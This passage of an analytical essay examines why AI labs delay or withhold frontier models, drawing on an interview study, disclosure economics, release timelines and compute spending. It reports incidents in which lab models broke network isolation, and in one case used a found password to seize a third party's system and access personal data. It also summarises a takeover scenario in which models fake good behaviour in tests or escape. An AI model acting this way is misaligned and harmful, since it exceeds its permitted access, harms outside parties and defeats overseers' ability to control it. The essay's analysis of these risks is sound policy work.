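Theft of the weights is a much poorer reason to hold a model back. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's or its cloud provider's servers. Wider sale may add some risk by putting copies in more data centres, but the threats that CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports from the prospectus are state hackers, insiders and job applicants with false identities, none of whom need the model to be on sale. Delaney and Acharya think an unreleased model is the better target, because a thief who waits for the release gets something months old. Anthropic responded to the danger of theft by delaying pretraining, for more than a month according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing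 reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. That is more logical than withholding a finished model, whose weights already exist and can be stolen.

Loss of control has become a serious motive for holding a model back since the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that four Anthropic models reached real outside systems during safety evaluations, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had left the internet connection on. One of them, an early version, found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and accessed an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models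 deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

None of these incidents required a public release, so they are reasons to slow down training, testing and internal use at least as much as to delay release. Release does add some danger, because customers run far more sessions and watch them less closely. But internal use has its own dangers, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that flaws passed from one model to its successors could be difficult to detect or fix. A lab that cites loss of control as a reason to withhold a model, while using it heavily itself, should explain why internal use is safer.

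### The pressures to release

Investors give labs a reason to release models. In 2025, a startup founder in the interview study said that labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to do it. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments by the end of June 2026. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, so it could afford some months of weaker sales. It has less freedom in the longer run, because by the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

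A stock listing makes the pressure to release models more regular. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives November 19 as the expected first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, at an offer price of $83. Quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45% before the listing, and the company's estimated value had fallen. After a bad quarter, a listed company with a stronger unreleased model can easily improve the next quarter's results by releasing it. Anthropic's founders can resist this pressure. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and its legal form obliges it to weigh its public-benefit purpose against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the faster self-improving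 AI seemed to be coming, the more a delay might help the company. He may have meant that an unlisted company is freer to forgo sales, though the report doesn't give his reasons.

Commercial pressure can also change how much of a released model a lab holds back. In early September, with its prospectus expected soon, Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos with looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* cites Anthropic's figures of 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Customers had complained that the models refused legitimate requests, so the company may have just been fixing a fault. OpenAI was also preparing to list but restricted Astra's cyber abilities in the same week, so a planned listing evidently doesn't affect every lab the same way.

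Competitors' launches are probably the strongest pressure to release a model. Once a rival sells something as good, a lab that holds back loses customers and protects very little. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter partly because Astra was impressive. Prices are also falling, so a model may be worth less if the lab releases it later. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July.

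Leaks and pride put less pressure on a lab to release a model than they might seem to. Participants in the interview study mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. But a leak, like the one that exposed Mythos in March, only forces a company to admit that a model exists. Researchers who want recognition can publish results without releasing the model. OpenAI announced in 2025 that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a later unreleased model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, as Mills notes. Some of the staff Mills spoke to also want the strongest models kept in-house.

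### What AI researchers expected

The interview study, published in March 2026, is the best available evidence of what people in the field think labs will do. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

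One question was whether AI companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave a more nuanced reply, including three who thought it would vary by company. The abstract's higher figure, 17 of 25, counts those who made a looser prediction, that labs or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

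The authors also counted the interviews in which each reason came up:

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | Internal use | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Release | 6 |
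| Value of specialised uses outside the lab | Release | 4 |
| Knowledge will spread anyway | Release | 3 |

Specialised use is mentioned only four times, but it deserves more attention. A researcher at a frontier lab argued that AI companies know very little about any field except AI, so they gain more by trading with everyone else than by trying to automate the world themselves. If so, the best uses of a strong model are often ones its developer would never find.

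These counts measure how often participants mentioned a reason, and someone could mention a reason without finding it decisive. The sample wasn't random, and most people who were invited didn't take part. The authors recruited some participants by searching for papers on self-improvement, which probably favoured people with strong opinions about it. Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories, and the first author alone worked out the list of reasons.

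Anthropic's decisions about Fable and Mythos already provide a little evidence about the prediction. The study counted any system that could meaningfully contribute to building frontier models. Fable seems to qualify, given how Anthropic's researchers use it, and Anthropic put it on general sale, so the minority of four were right about that model. But Anthropic also blocked outsiders from using it for frontier AI development and kept Mythos more restricted. So far, the most accurate prediction is the compromise some participants described, in which labs sell weaker versions and keep the full capabilities for themselves.

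### Should labs delay public release?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, recommends against delaying a model's public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. Most of the safety debate assumes instead that delaying a risky model is the cautious choice.

The argument begins with a simplified path to an AI takeover. A lab uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. The lab releases the successor, which takes over if it has both the ability and the desire. If it doesn't, the lab uses it internally and the cycle repeats. The takeover happens after a release, but a safety check at that point may come too late, because the successor got its goals from the earlier model that did the research. By the time a model could take over, it might also be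 able to fake good behaviour in tests, win the political argument over its own release, or escape. Competition would also create pressure to release it. On this argument, the time to intervene is before a lab hands its research to a model.

Delaying release also has drawbacks. A large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand what is coming, concentrates power in a few companies, and keeps outside safety researchers from studying the best systems. The author thinks a restricted release such as Project Glasswing loses most of the benefits of a public release, and would have released Mythos soon after training. The author would even have labs release models close to automating AI research to the public before using them for that research, which is the reverse of current practice.

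This argument is persuasive about where the danger of loss of control lies, and the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later supports it. It is less persuasive about what release would achieve, because public access helps only if people respond to what they see, and they may respond too slowly to matter. The author calls the view tentative and says the biggest drawback of release may be that it helps rivals' research, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's margin. On misuse, the author thinks delay helps in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and probably does harm after that.

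The best case for delay concerns the near term. Delaney and Acharya propose using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it to exploit them. This works only if the lab gives defenders access during the delay and they can fix the flaws in time. If open models are about four months behind, and if that average holds for hacking, attackers will soon have a similar model with no safeguards that a company can enforce. A three-month delay could therefore prevent a lot of damage if defenders use it well, but delaying for a year would mostly withhold the model from honest customers.

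The buffer suits cybersecurity better than biology, because a software patch takes much less time than a new vaccine. The AI Futures essay suggests that refusals are a better defence in biology, because a model can refuse dangerous requests without hampering defenders much. A lab can build those refusals into a model it sells, provided they are harder to get around than Fable's were.

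## How much a single signal can prove

Outsiders can't observe a lab's motives, so they have to infer them from signals such as how long staff have used a model, whether outside testers have seen it, and what the company says or doesn't say. A signal helps distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other.

Internal use fits withholding well, since a lab that keeps a model for itself will presumably use it, but internal use may also be common before a release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, OpenAI's staff apparently had GPT-5.5 before the public did, and Anthropic's staff had early use of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If labs use nearly every model internally first, internal use is about as probable for a model that will go on sale next month as for one that never will.

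In *Good News and Bad News*, a paper on the economics of information, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Neutral news should not change anyone's beliefs. The existence of a stronger model inside a large lab is close to neutral, because large labs normally have one.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation starts with the prior odds, which are the odds on one explanation against another before the signal arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds:

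posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that labs have four models in pre-release testing for every one they are withholding. The prior odds that one of these models is being withheld are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An outsider learns that staff have used a certain model for a long time and that the company has given no release date. If this is three times as likely for a withheld model as for one in testing, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. The outsider then learns that no outside testers have seen the model. If that is twice as likely for a withheld model, the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%.

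Counting models gives the same answer. Suppose that of 100 unreleased models, 20 are withheld and 80 are in testing, and that 60% of the withheld models and 20% of those in testing have had long internal use with no release date. That leaves 12 withheld models and 16 in testing. If half of the 12 and a quarter of the 16 also have no outside testers, 6 withheld models and 4 in testing show both signs.

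The two signals may not be independent evidence, although the second step treats them that way. If labs mostly bring in outside testers shortly before a launch, a model far from launch will usually have none, whatever the reason for the wait, and the distant launch causes both signals. Suppose that among models with long internal use and no release date, 90% of the withheld ones and 75% of those in testing have no outside testers. The second ratio is then only 1.2, which makes the odds 3.6 to 4 and the probability of withholding 47%. The second signal adds four percentage points, not the seventeen it seemed to add before.

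If a lack of outside testers is evidence that a model is being withheld, their presence is evidence that it is in pre-release testing. In the version with independent signals, 6 of the 12 withheld models and 12 of the 16 in testing have outside testers, so an outsider who learns that testers have seen the model should lower the probability of withholding from 43% to 33%.

The starting point matters as much as the signals do:

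| Prior odds of withholding to testing | Before any signal | After long internal use (ratio 3) | Also no outside testers, independent (ratio 2) | Also no outside testers, shared cause (ratio 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 5% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 43% | 60% | 47% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 86% | 78% |

Two people can therefore accept the same evidence and likelihood ratios and still reach opposite conclusions. They should at least agree on which evidence is stronger, because Milgrom proves that two signals ranked by their likelihood ratios keep the same order under any prior that leaves some doubt.

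Nobody knows the real prior odds. Half of those who gave a clear answer in interviews by Field and colleagues expected internal use, but this doesn't justify even odds, because the question was about models capable of AI research and the forecast doesn't carry over to every unreleased model. It is also possible to count the same fact twice. If someone bases the prior only on models that staff have used for six months without a release date, a larger share of those will be withheld. That prior already includes the effect of long internal use, so multiplying the odds by three for it again would be a mistake.

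Reaching a confident answer takes a lot of evidence. To move from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to odds of 9 to 1 (90%), an outsider needs signals with a combined likelihood ratio of 36. Three fully independent signals with a ratio of 3 each give only 27.

### What silence shows

If a lab doesn't say why it hasn't released a model, many people would take its silence as a sign that it has something to hide. A well-known argument in economics supports that inference.

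Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. The seller may print a number on the box or leave it blank, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If he prints "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. If he prints nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by printing the true number. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman shows that it holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

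Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman on commission who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman tells him everything.

To apply the argument to AI labs, we can rank the possible reasons for not releasing a model by how good the company would look if people knew. Ordinary testing with a launch next month is near the top, and keeping the model to stay ahead of rivals is near the bottom. A lab with the best reason would prove it, so a lab with the next-best reason would have to prove that one or people would assume something worse. This would continue down the list until only labs with the worst reason were silent, and people could then infer that reason from a lab's silence.

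This would be convenient for outsiders, but it works only if disclosure has no downside and can be verified, and if the audience knows there is something to disclose. None of these conditions holds for an unreleased model.

The simplest exception to unravelling is the cost of disclosure, which Verrecchia described in 1983 and included in his 2001 survey, *Essays on Disclosure*. If disclosure costs something, a company discloses only news good enough to cover the cost and withholds the rest, even when its audience is rational and suspicious. In the apple example, if each apple is worth $1, every number of apples is equally likely, and an honest label costs $10, a seller with 20 apples earns $10 after paying for the label. If everyone with fewer than 20 leaves the box blank, a blank box holds about ten apples on average, so he would also earn about $10 without a label. Sellers with fewer than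 20 apples therefore stay silent, and a buyer who assumes that a blank box is empty will usually be wrong.

In this example the cut-off is twice the cost of the label. If the label costs $30, sellers with fewer than 60 apples stay silent, and if it costs $50, hardly anyone prints one. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, gives Verrecchia's general result that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost.

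Proving that a model is really in testing can do an AI lab serious harm. The lab might have to publish test scores, known faults and a schedule, which would show rivals how far ahead it is and attackers which safeguards don't work yet. A lab with an innocent reason for waiting could easily decide that convincing outsiders isn't worth this. The harm tends to shrink as the information ages, which Verrecchia offers as a reason why companies report some things late. A lab's silence is therefore easier to excuse while its model is well ahead of the market than after competitors have started selling something as good.

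Theory is divided on whether a lab with close rivals should be expected to say less. According to Verrecchia, models in which a new firm might enter the market predict that more competition leads to more disclosure, while models in which both firms already sell the product predict less. The leading AI labs look more like the second case, but Verrecchia warns that results in this literature are highly sensitive to the modeller's assumptions.

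The other main exception comes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which asks why managers hold back information even when competitors couldn't use it. One answer is that the audience doesn't know whether the manager has any information. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product and sometimes gets an inconclusive result. He announces the result if it shows high quality but says nothing if it shows low quality. Buyers can't distinguish his silence from that of an honest seller whose test was inconclusive, so they think slightly too well of the bad product.

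An AI lab may publish nothing because it has not yet worked out what its model can do, or because it has and disliked the answer. Milgrom points out that his result holds only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves to others the case where the amount of information is unverifiable. Outsiders cannot verify such a statement from an AI lab.

Silence can even be mild evidence that a lab has no better model in reserve. If 40 of 100 labs have a finished model better than the one they sell, and half of those 40 announce it, then 80 labs are silent and 20 of them have such a model. Silence should therefore lower the probability that a lab has one from 40% to 25%. Under the unravelling argument, the same silence would be close to proof of the worst case.

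Unlike the apple seller, who wants everyone to believe that his box is full, an AI lab has several audiences with different interests. A powerful model in reserve is good news for shareholders but may alarm a regulator, so "assume the worst" doesn't lead to a single conclusion. Some companies also have a policy of never commenting on unreleased products. If a lab would say nothing whatever its reason for not releasing a model, its silence is neutral in Milgrom's sense. Silence is more informative when a lab that normally talks about its plans suddenly stops.

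A company's response to a leak can show that it had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider a case in which investors learn bad news on their own and managers then disclose that things aren't as bad as investors feared. The managers evidently already had this information and had withheld it. Likewise, if a leak suggests that a lab has a dangerous model and the lab publishes detailed, reassuring test results two days later, it almost certainly had those results before the leak. This shows that the lab withheld information, but not why it withheld the model.

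### Cheap statements and costly acts

A lab that is still testing a model can say so, but a lab that is withholding one can make the same claim just as easily, and outsiders can't check it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If both kinds of lab would make the statement, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Unverifiable statements can still be informative. In Verrecchia's survey, cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, and speaking to two audiences at once can make a claim more credible. For example, a lab that exaggerates its unreleased model to impress investors may also attract regulators' attention. Reputation helps too, because a company that expects to make many more announcements has something to lose if people catch it lying about this one. Each lab's record of past statements is a better guide than theory to how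 much trust it deserves.

Acts are often better evidence than statements, but only when they are easier for those who have the quality in question than for those who don't. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, which Milgrom cites, talented workers get more education to show employers that they are talented. This works if studying is easier for them than for everyone else. An act that is equally hard for both groups doesn't distinguish them, however hard it is.

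A lab that plans to sell its model has an obvious reason to pay outside testers, say, $2 million, but a lab that plans to keep its model may want the same tests before letting its own staff rely on it. The price is the same for both, so the payment helps tell them apart only if the second lab has less use for the results. Very few labs would sign a contract to deliver the model to customers by March, with a $50 million penalty for failing, unless they meant to deliver. A lab that is 90% sure of releasing the model expects to lose $5 million on the penalty clause, while one that has already decided against release expects to lose the full $50 million.

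Grossman describes a similar device in his discussion of warranties. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car is built, but he can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee against breakdown. A release date with a penalty would work the same way, since everyone can see whether the model is on sale. In Grossman's model, a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that his product is of lower quality. It would be wrong to draw a similar conclusion about an AI lab that refuses a binding date, because a careful lab has good reasons to refuse. Testing may find something that should delay the release, and a $50 million penalty would give managers a reason to ignore it.

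Giving up revenue is the costly act that people mention most often. If a lab could earn billions from a model and doesn't sell it, that is good evidence that the lab has a serious reason and isn't just careless or indecisive. But it shows little about what the reason is, because a lab that fears misuse gives up the same sales as one that wants to keep its lead.

### The cases nobody sees

Past cases are the natural source for all of these ratios, but they don't include any model that was perfectly concealed. Outsiders learn about a model only if the company announces it or eventually releases it, someone leaks it, or an accident exposes it.

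The public record overstates how often labs withhold models for security reasons. Companies are fairly willing to say they are holding a model back because it is dangerous, which makes them look responsible and the model look impressive. They have less reason to announce that they are keeping one to stay ahead. Suppose labs withhold ten models for security and ten for strategic reasons, and that nine of the first ten become public but only two of the second. An outsider who studies the eleven known cases will conclude that security accounts for 82% of withholding, when it accounts for half.

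The known cases may also be unusual in other ways. A model that hundreds of employees use every day is more likely to leak than one that a small team uses for a few research problems. Heavy internal use will therefore seem more typical of withheld models than it is, and its likelihood ratio will be too high. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues called internal-only deployment a big risk factor because "there's just less information". That lack of information also makes it hard to learn how common the practice is.

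The absence of a leak is evidence that a lab has no hidden model, and this evidence is stronger if the lab is prone to leaks. Suppose a secret model would have a 70% chance of leaking within a year. A year without a leak then has a probability of 30% if the model exists and 100% if it doesn't, so someone who thought the model was 50% likely to exist should lower that estimate to 23%. If the chance of a leak is only 10%, a year without one should lower it only to 47%. People in the field leak and boast so readily that labs would probably struggle to hide a heavily used flagship model for long. A training method known to a dozen people would be easier to hide.

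### More than two explanations

The example so far has compared only withholding and testing. A model may also be unreleased because it is exploratory or because its developer is waiting for chips, and a developer may withhold a model for security or for strategic reasons.

The following table divides the same 100 invented models into more categories. Of the 20 withheld models, 15 are withheld for security and 5 for strategic reasons. The 80 that the first example treated as in testing now include some exploratory models and some delayed by a chip shortage. The signal is long internal use with no release date.

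| Explanation | Models | Probability of the signal | Models with the signal | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | 60 | 20% | 12 | 60% | 31% |
| Exploratory model | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10% | 23% |
| Shortage of chips | 10 | 60% | 6 | 10% | 15% |
| Security withholding | 15 | 60% | 9 | 15% | 23% |
| Strategic withholding | 5 | 60% | 3 | 5% | 8% |

The signal is strong evidence against testing, whose probability falls by about half. But the probability of strategic withholding rises only from 5% to 8%, because the signal is at least as likely under the other explanations, which also started with higher probabilities. The two kinds of withholding total 31%, compared with 43% in the two-way example, which was too high because it left out the other explanations.

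A common mistake in arguments about AI labs is to conclude, from evidence that a model is no longer being tested, that the company is keeping it to beat its rivals. Even if testing is over, that conclusion requires evidence that is more probable under strategic withholding than under each of the other explanations.

Such evidence is hard to find, partly because some security motives closely resemble commercial ones. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models, argues that AI is making software flaws so easy to find that attackers will discover them whether or not anyone discloses them. On this view, defenders' only remaining head start comes from having the newest model while attackers are still a generation behind. A lab that accepts this argument wants its best model to be ahead of its adversaries' models, and so does a lab that wants to dominate the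 market. Internal documents about the value of such a lead would therefore fit either motive.

Who gets access during the delay is a better way to tell pre-release testing from withheld capability. A lab that wants to give defenders a head start should be sharing the model with people who maintain important software. If no defender has access, that motive is much less likely. The lab could still fear theft or loss of control, which might reasonably lead it to keep the model from defenders too.

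Terms of use can also help explain why a lab limits access to a model. Suppose a lab sells a model for everything except building rival AI systems. Neither a chip shortage nor unfinished testing explains that restriction, but strategic withholding explains it very well. However, a government or a lab that fears a hostile state catching up would want the same restriction, so an outsider would still need to know whether the lab makes exceptions for friendly competitors.

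## What delays and computing use reveal

To judge whether a model is overdue, an outsider needs to know how long a release normally takes. Stix et al. and Field et al. both cite the six months OpenAI took to release GPT-4, a figure from the company's own page for the model, *GPT-4* (2023).

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, and it kept changing the model while they worked. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before the public release. LifeArchitect's reference page *GPT-4* quotes a passage from the GPT-4 paper that puts the same work at eight months. August to mid-March is about seven months, so the difference may be due to rounding.

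### Release intervals since GPT-4

The dates for later models are patchier. Most of the testing dates in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from system cards and METR's reports using Claude Opus 4.6. Miclchen spot-checked the list and advises readers to consult the originals. Its GPT-4 entry matches the system card, but the list is the only source here for its later entries, so they deserve slightly less trust. The weakest source is *The OpenAI trajectory*, an anonymous blog post that gives the launch day of GPT-5.5 and an unconfirmed start date for internal testing of GPT-5.6. Epoch AI estimated when GPT-4.5's training ended, and the dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic.

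Astra's announcement date is the day OpenAI described it as an upcoming model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) the same day.

| Model | Training ended | Internal use began | Outside testers got access | Announced | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Unknown | From August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 |
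| GPT-4o | Unknown | Unknown | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | May 13, 2024 |
| o1-preview | Unknown | Unknown | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | About September 2024 (estimate) | Unknown | Unknown | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | Unknown | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown | Unknown | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
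| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | Unknown | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | November 24, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | Unknown | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | February 24, 2026 | Unknown | April 7, 2026 | None, partners only |
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Unknown | April 2, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | April 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | April 30, 2026 (unconfirmed) | Unknown | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 (planned date) |
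| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 7, 2026 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 2026 | None at announcement |

GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended, and GPT-4.5 after about five months if Epoch's estimate is right. The time from first outside access to release is much shorter. For the six models since September 2024 with both of those dates, it ranged from 7 to 28 days, with a median of 11.5. Only Mythos Preview has a firm date for first internal use, which was six weeks before its announcement. If the anonymously sourced date for GPT-5.6 is correct, OpenAI's staff had that model eight weeks before the first customers did.

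These intervals leave out any model that a lab has kept entirely to itself, so the average wait for all finished models must be longer than the table shows.

### How long outside testers get

Outside testers may have the model for only part of that wait. METR had a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. It spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three on GPT-5. SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology, had GPT-5.5 for eight days. In 2024, Google said only that testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The original documents sometimes disagree, as with METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, which lasted 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR.

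Outside testers had unusually little time with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, got its first checkpoint 12 days before launch. According to miclchen, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, often through one rate-limited connection shared with other groups. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Of the six recent models with dates for both first outside access and release, only GPT-5 had a gap that long. The gap was four weeks, and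 METR spent three of them on active evaluation.

The usual wait therefore reflects how much time labs allow for testing, and is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. A lab that followed the European code would look slow next to its rivals, and a careless reader of the table might suspect it of withholding capability. Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training. If labs agree, outsiders will see models much earlier, and the gap between that first access and release will grow even if the labs' motives stay the same.

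### Reading a delay

Whether a delay is unusual depends on the event it is measured from. A model that finished pretraining four months ago is on a schedule similar to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but one that outside testers received four months ago has gone unreleased for longer after that step than any model in the table since GPT-4. People who spread rumours that a lab "has had it for months" rarely say which event they mean.

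The year matters too. In 2022 OpenAI had to develop many of its tests and filters as it went along. It also relied partly on data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some of this work could hardly have happened sooner.

By 2026, a six-month wait would have taken up most of an OpenAI model's commercial life. GPT-5.6 came out 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, and Astra followed 8 weeks later. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gives GPT-5 a lifetime of four months and concludes that OpenAI probably failed to recoup the model's development costs in that time. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, also from Epoch AI, gives market pressure as the likely reason OpenAI didn't spend longer training GPT-5. A company in that position is unlikely to leave a good model in routine testing for half a year, because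 the model would come out after two of its own successors.

If a lab that releases models every couple of months still hasn't released a finished, competitive one after six, the reason is probably something other than routine testing. The model may be exploratory, for example, or have a fault that nobody can fix, or the lab may be withholding it. But an unfamiliar danger can cause a delay as long as GPT-4's, because the lab again has to invent the tests and safeguards.

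The lab's other releases during a delay can help explain it. If a stronger model came out, the delayed one is probably obsolete. If only weaker models came out, the lab evidently had staff and testers available, so a general stoppage can't be the reason. A chip shortage could still be the reason, since weaker models usually need less computing power to run.

### False alarms

Sometimes a model that seems to be withheld has already been released under another name. People apparently expected OpenAI's model code-named Spud to become GPT-6, but according to *The OpenAI trajectory*, the company released it as GPT-5.5. Anyone still waiting for GPT-6 in May 2026 could have suspected OpenAI of withholding a model that was already available.

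A checkpoint can also become part of a later one without being released separately. GPT-4o's testers had snapshots from different stages of training, and SecureBio examined two snapshots of GPT-5.5, so a tester's leak may describe a version that never gets its own name. Developers can merge checkpoints too, for instance by averaging their weights. Specialists disagree about what counts as a separate model. OpenAI presented the model that achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as unreleased, while Field and colleagues describe it as a version of GPT-5.

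Building the product also takes time. OpenAI gave Astra a monitor that can interrupt a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before Astra continues, but if another company's software is calling the model, the task stops. Engineers have to build and test these responses for each product. Someone who saw Astra's test scores during that work could easily have taken it for a finished model that OpenAI was withholding.

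Lack of serving capacity is harder to rule out. Anthropic tells investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This seems to conflict with the spokesperson's statement in spring that compute was not a constraint, but that dispute was about serving 70 more organisations, which need far fewer chips than the general public does. SpaceX disclosed in a prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic's rented capacity at the Colossus data centres would increase in May and June 2026. Fable 5 was on sale by mid-June. The timing fits a chip shortage about as well as it fits Anthropic's stated reason, its new safeguards.

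The voluntary federal review can also add to the delay before a release, but nobody had published the review's details when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* appeared in August, so outsiders can't work out how many days of a delay to attribute to it.

### The training pauses of August to October 2026

OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many of Astra's workloads were still waiting on August 18 for engineers to move them into more secure environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first. On September 1, four days after the largest planned run restarted, OpenAI was still holding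 back some smaller experiments.

During its second pause, the 11 days from September 20, OpenAI had teams of agents probe its own research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services that let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming "internal inference" along with training on October 1. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, so OpenAI's own staff had also lost at least some use of its best models. That loss would not help a company keeping a model to itself for competitive advantage, so the safety explanation for this pause is more credible.

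Together the two pauses delayed reinforcement learning on OpenAI's leading models by about 25 days, and by more for any model that depended on the run OpenAI held until August 28. Such pauses mainly delay models that still need training. Astra launched on September 3, while some experimental runs were still on hold. If an OpenAI model was three months late that autumn, the pauses could explain a good part of the delay but probably not all of it.

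Outsiders can also easily keep blaming a pause after it has ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's announcement to October 23, three weeks after training restarted. OpenAI's pauses also don't explain delays at other labs. In mid-August Anthropic said it needed no pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, but its prospectus later disclosed the month-long delay to one pretraining run.

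### Where the computing goes

A model that staff use all day needs a lot of chips, so it should add noticeably to a lab's computing bill. Outsiders have rough figures for how two leading labs divide their computing spending.

Epoch AI's 2024 figures for OpenAI come from investor documents that journalists saw. The documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the final quarter. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The split for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from its October prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware, which had to estimate the cost of free access to Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives the same totals.

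| Company and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $2 billion | About $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.02 billion (at most 44%) | At least $1.20 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion (at most 27%) | At least $5.93 billion (at least 66%) |

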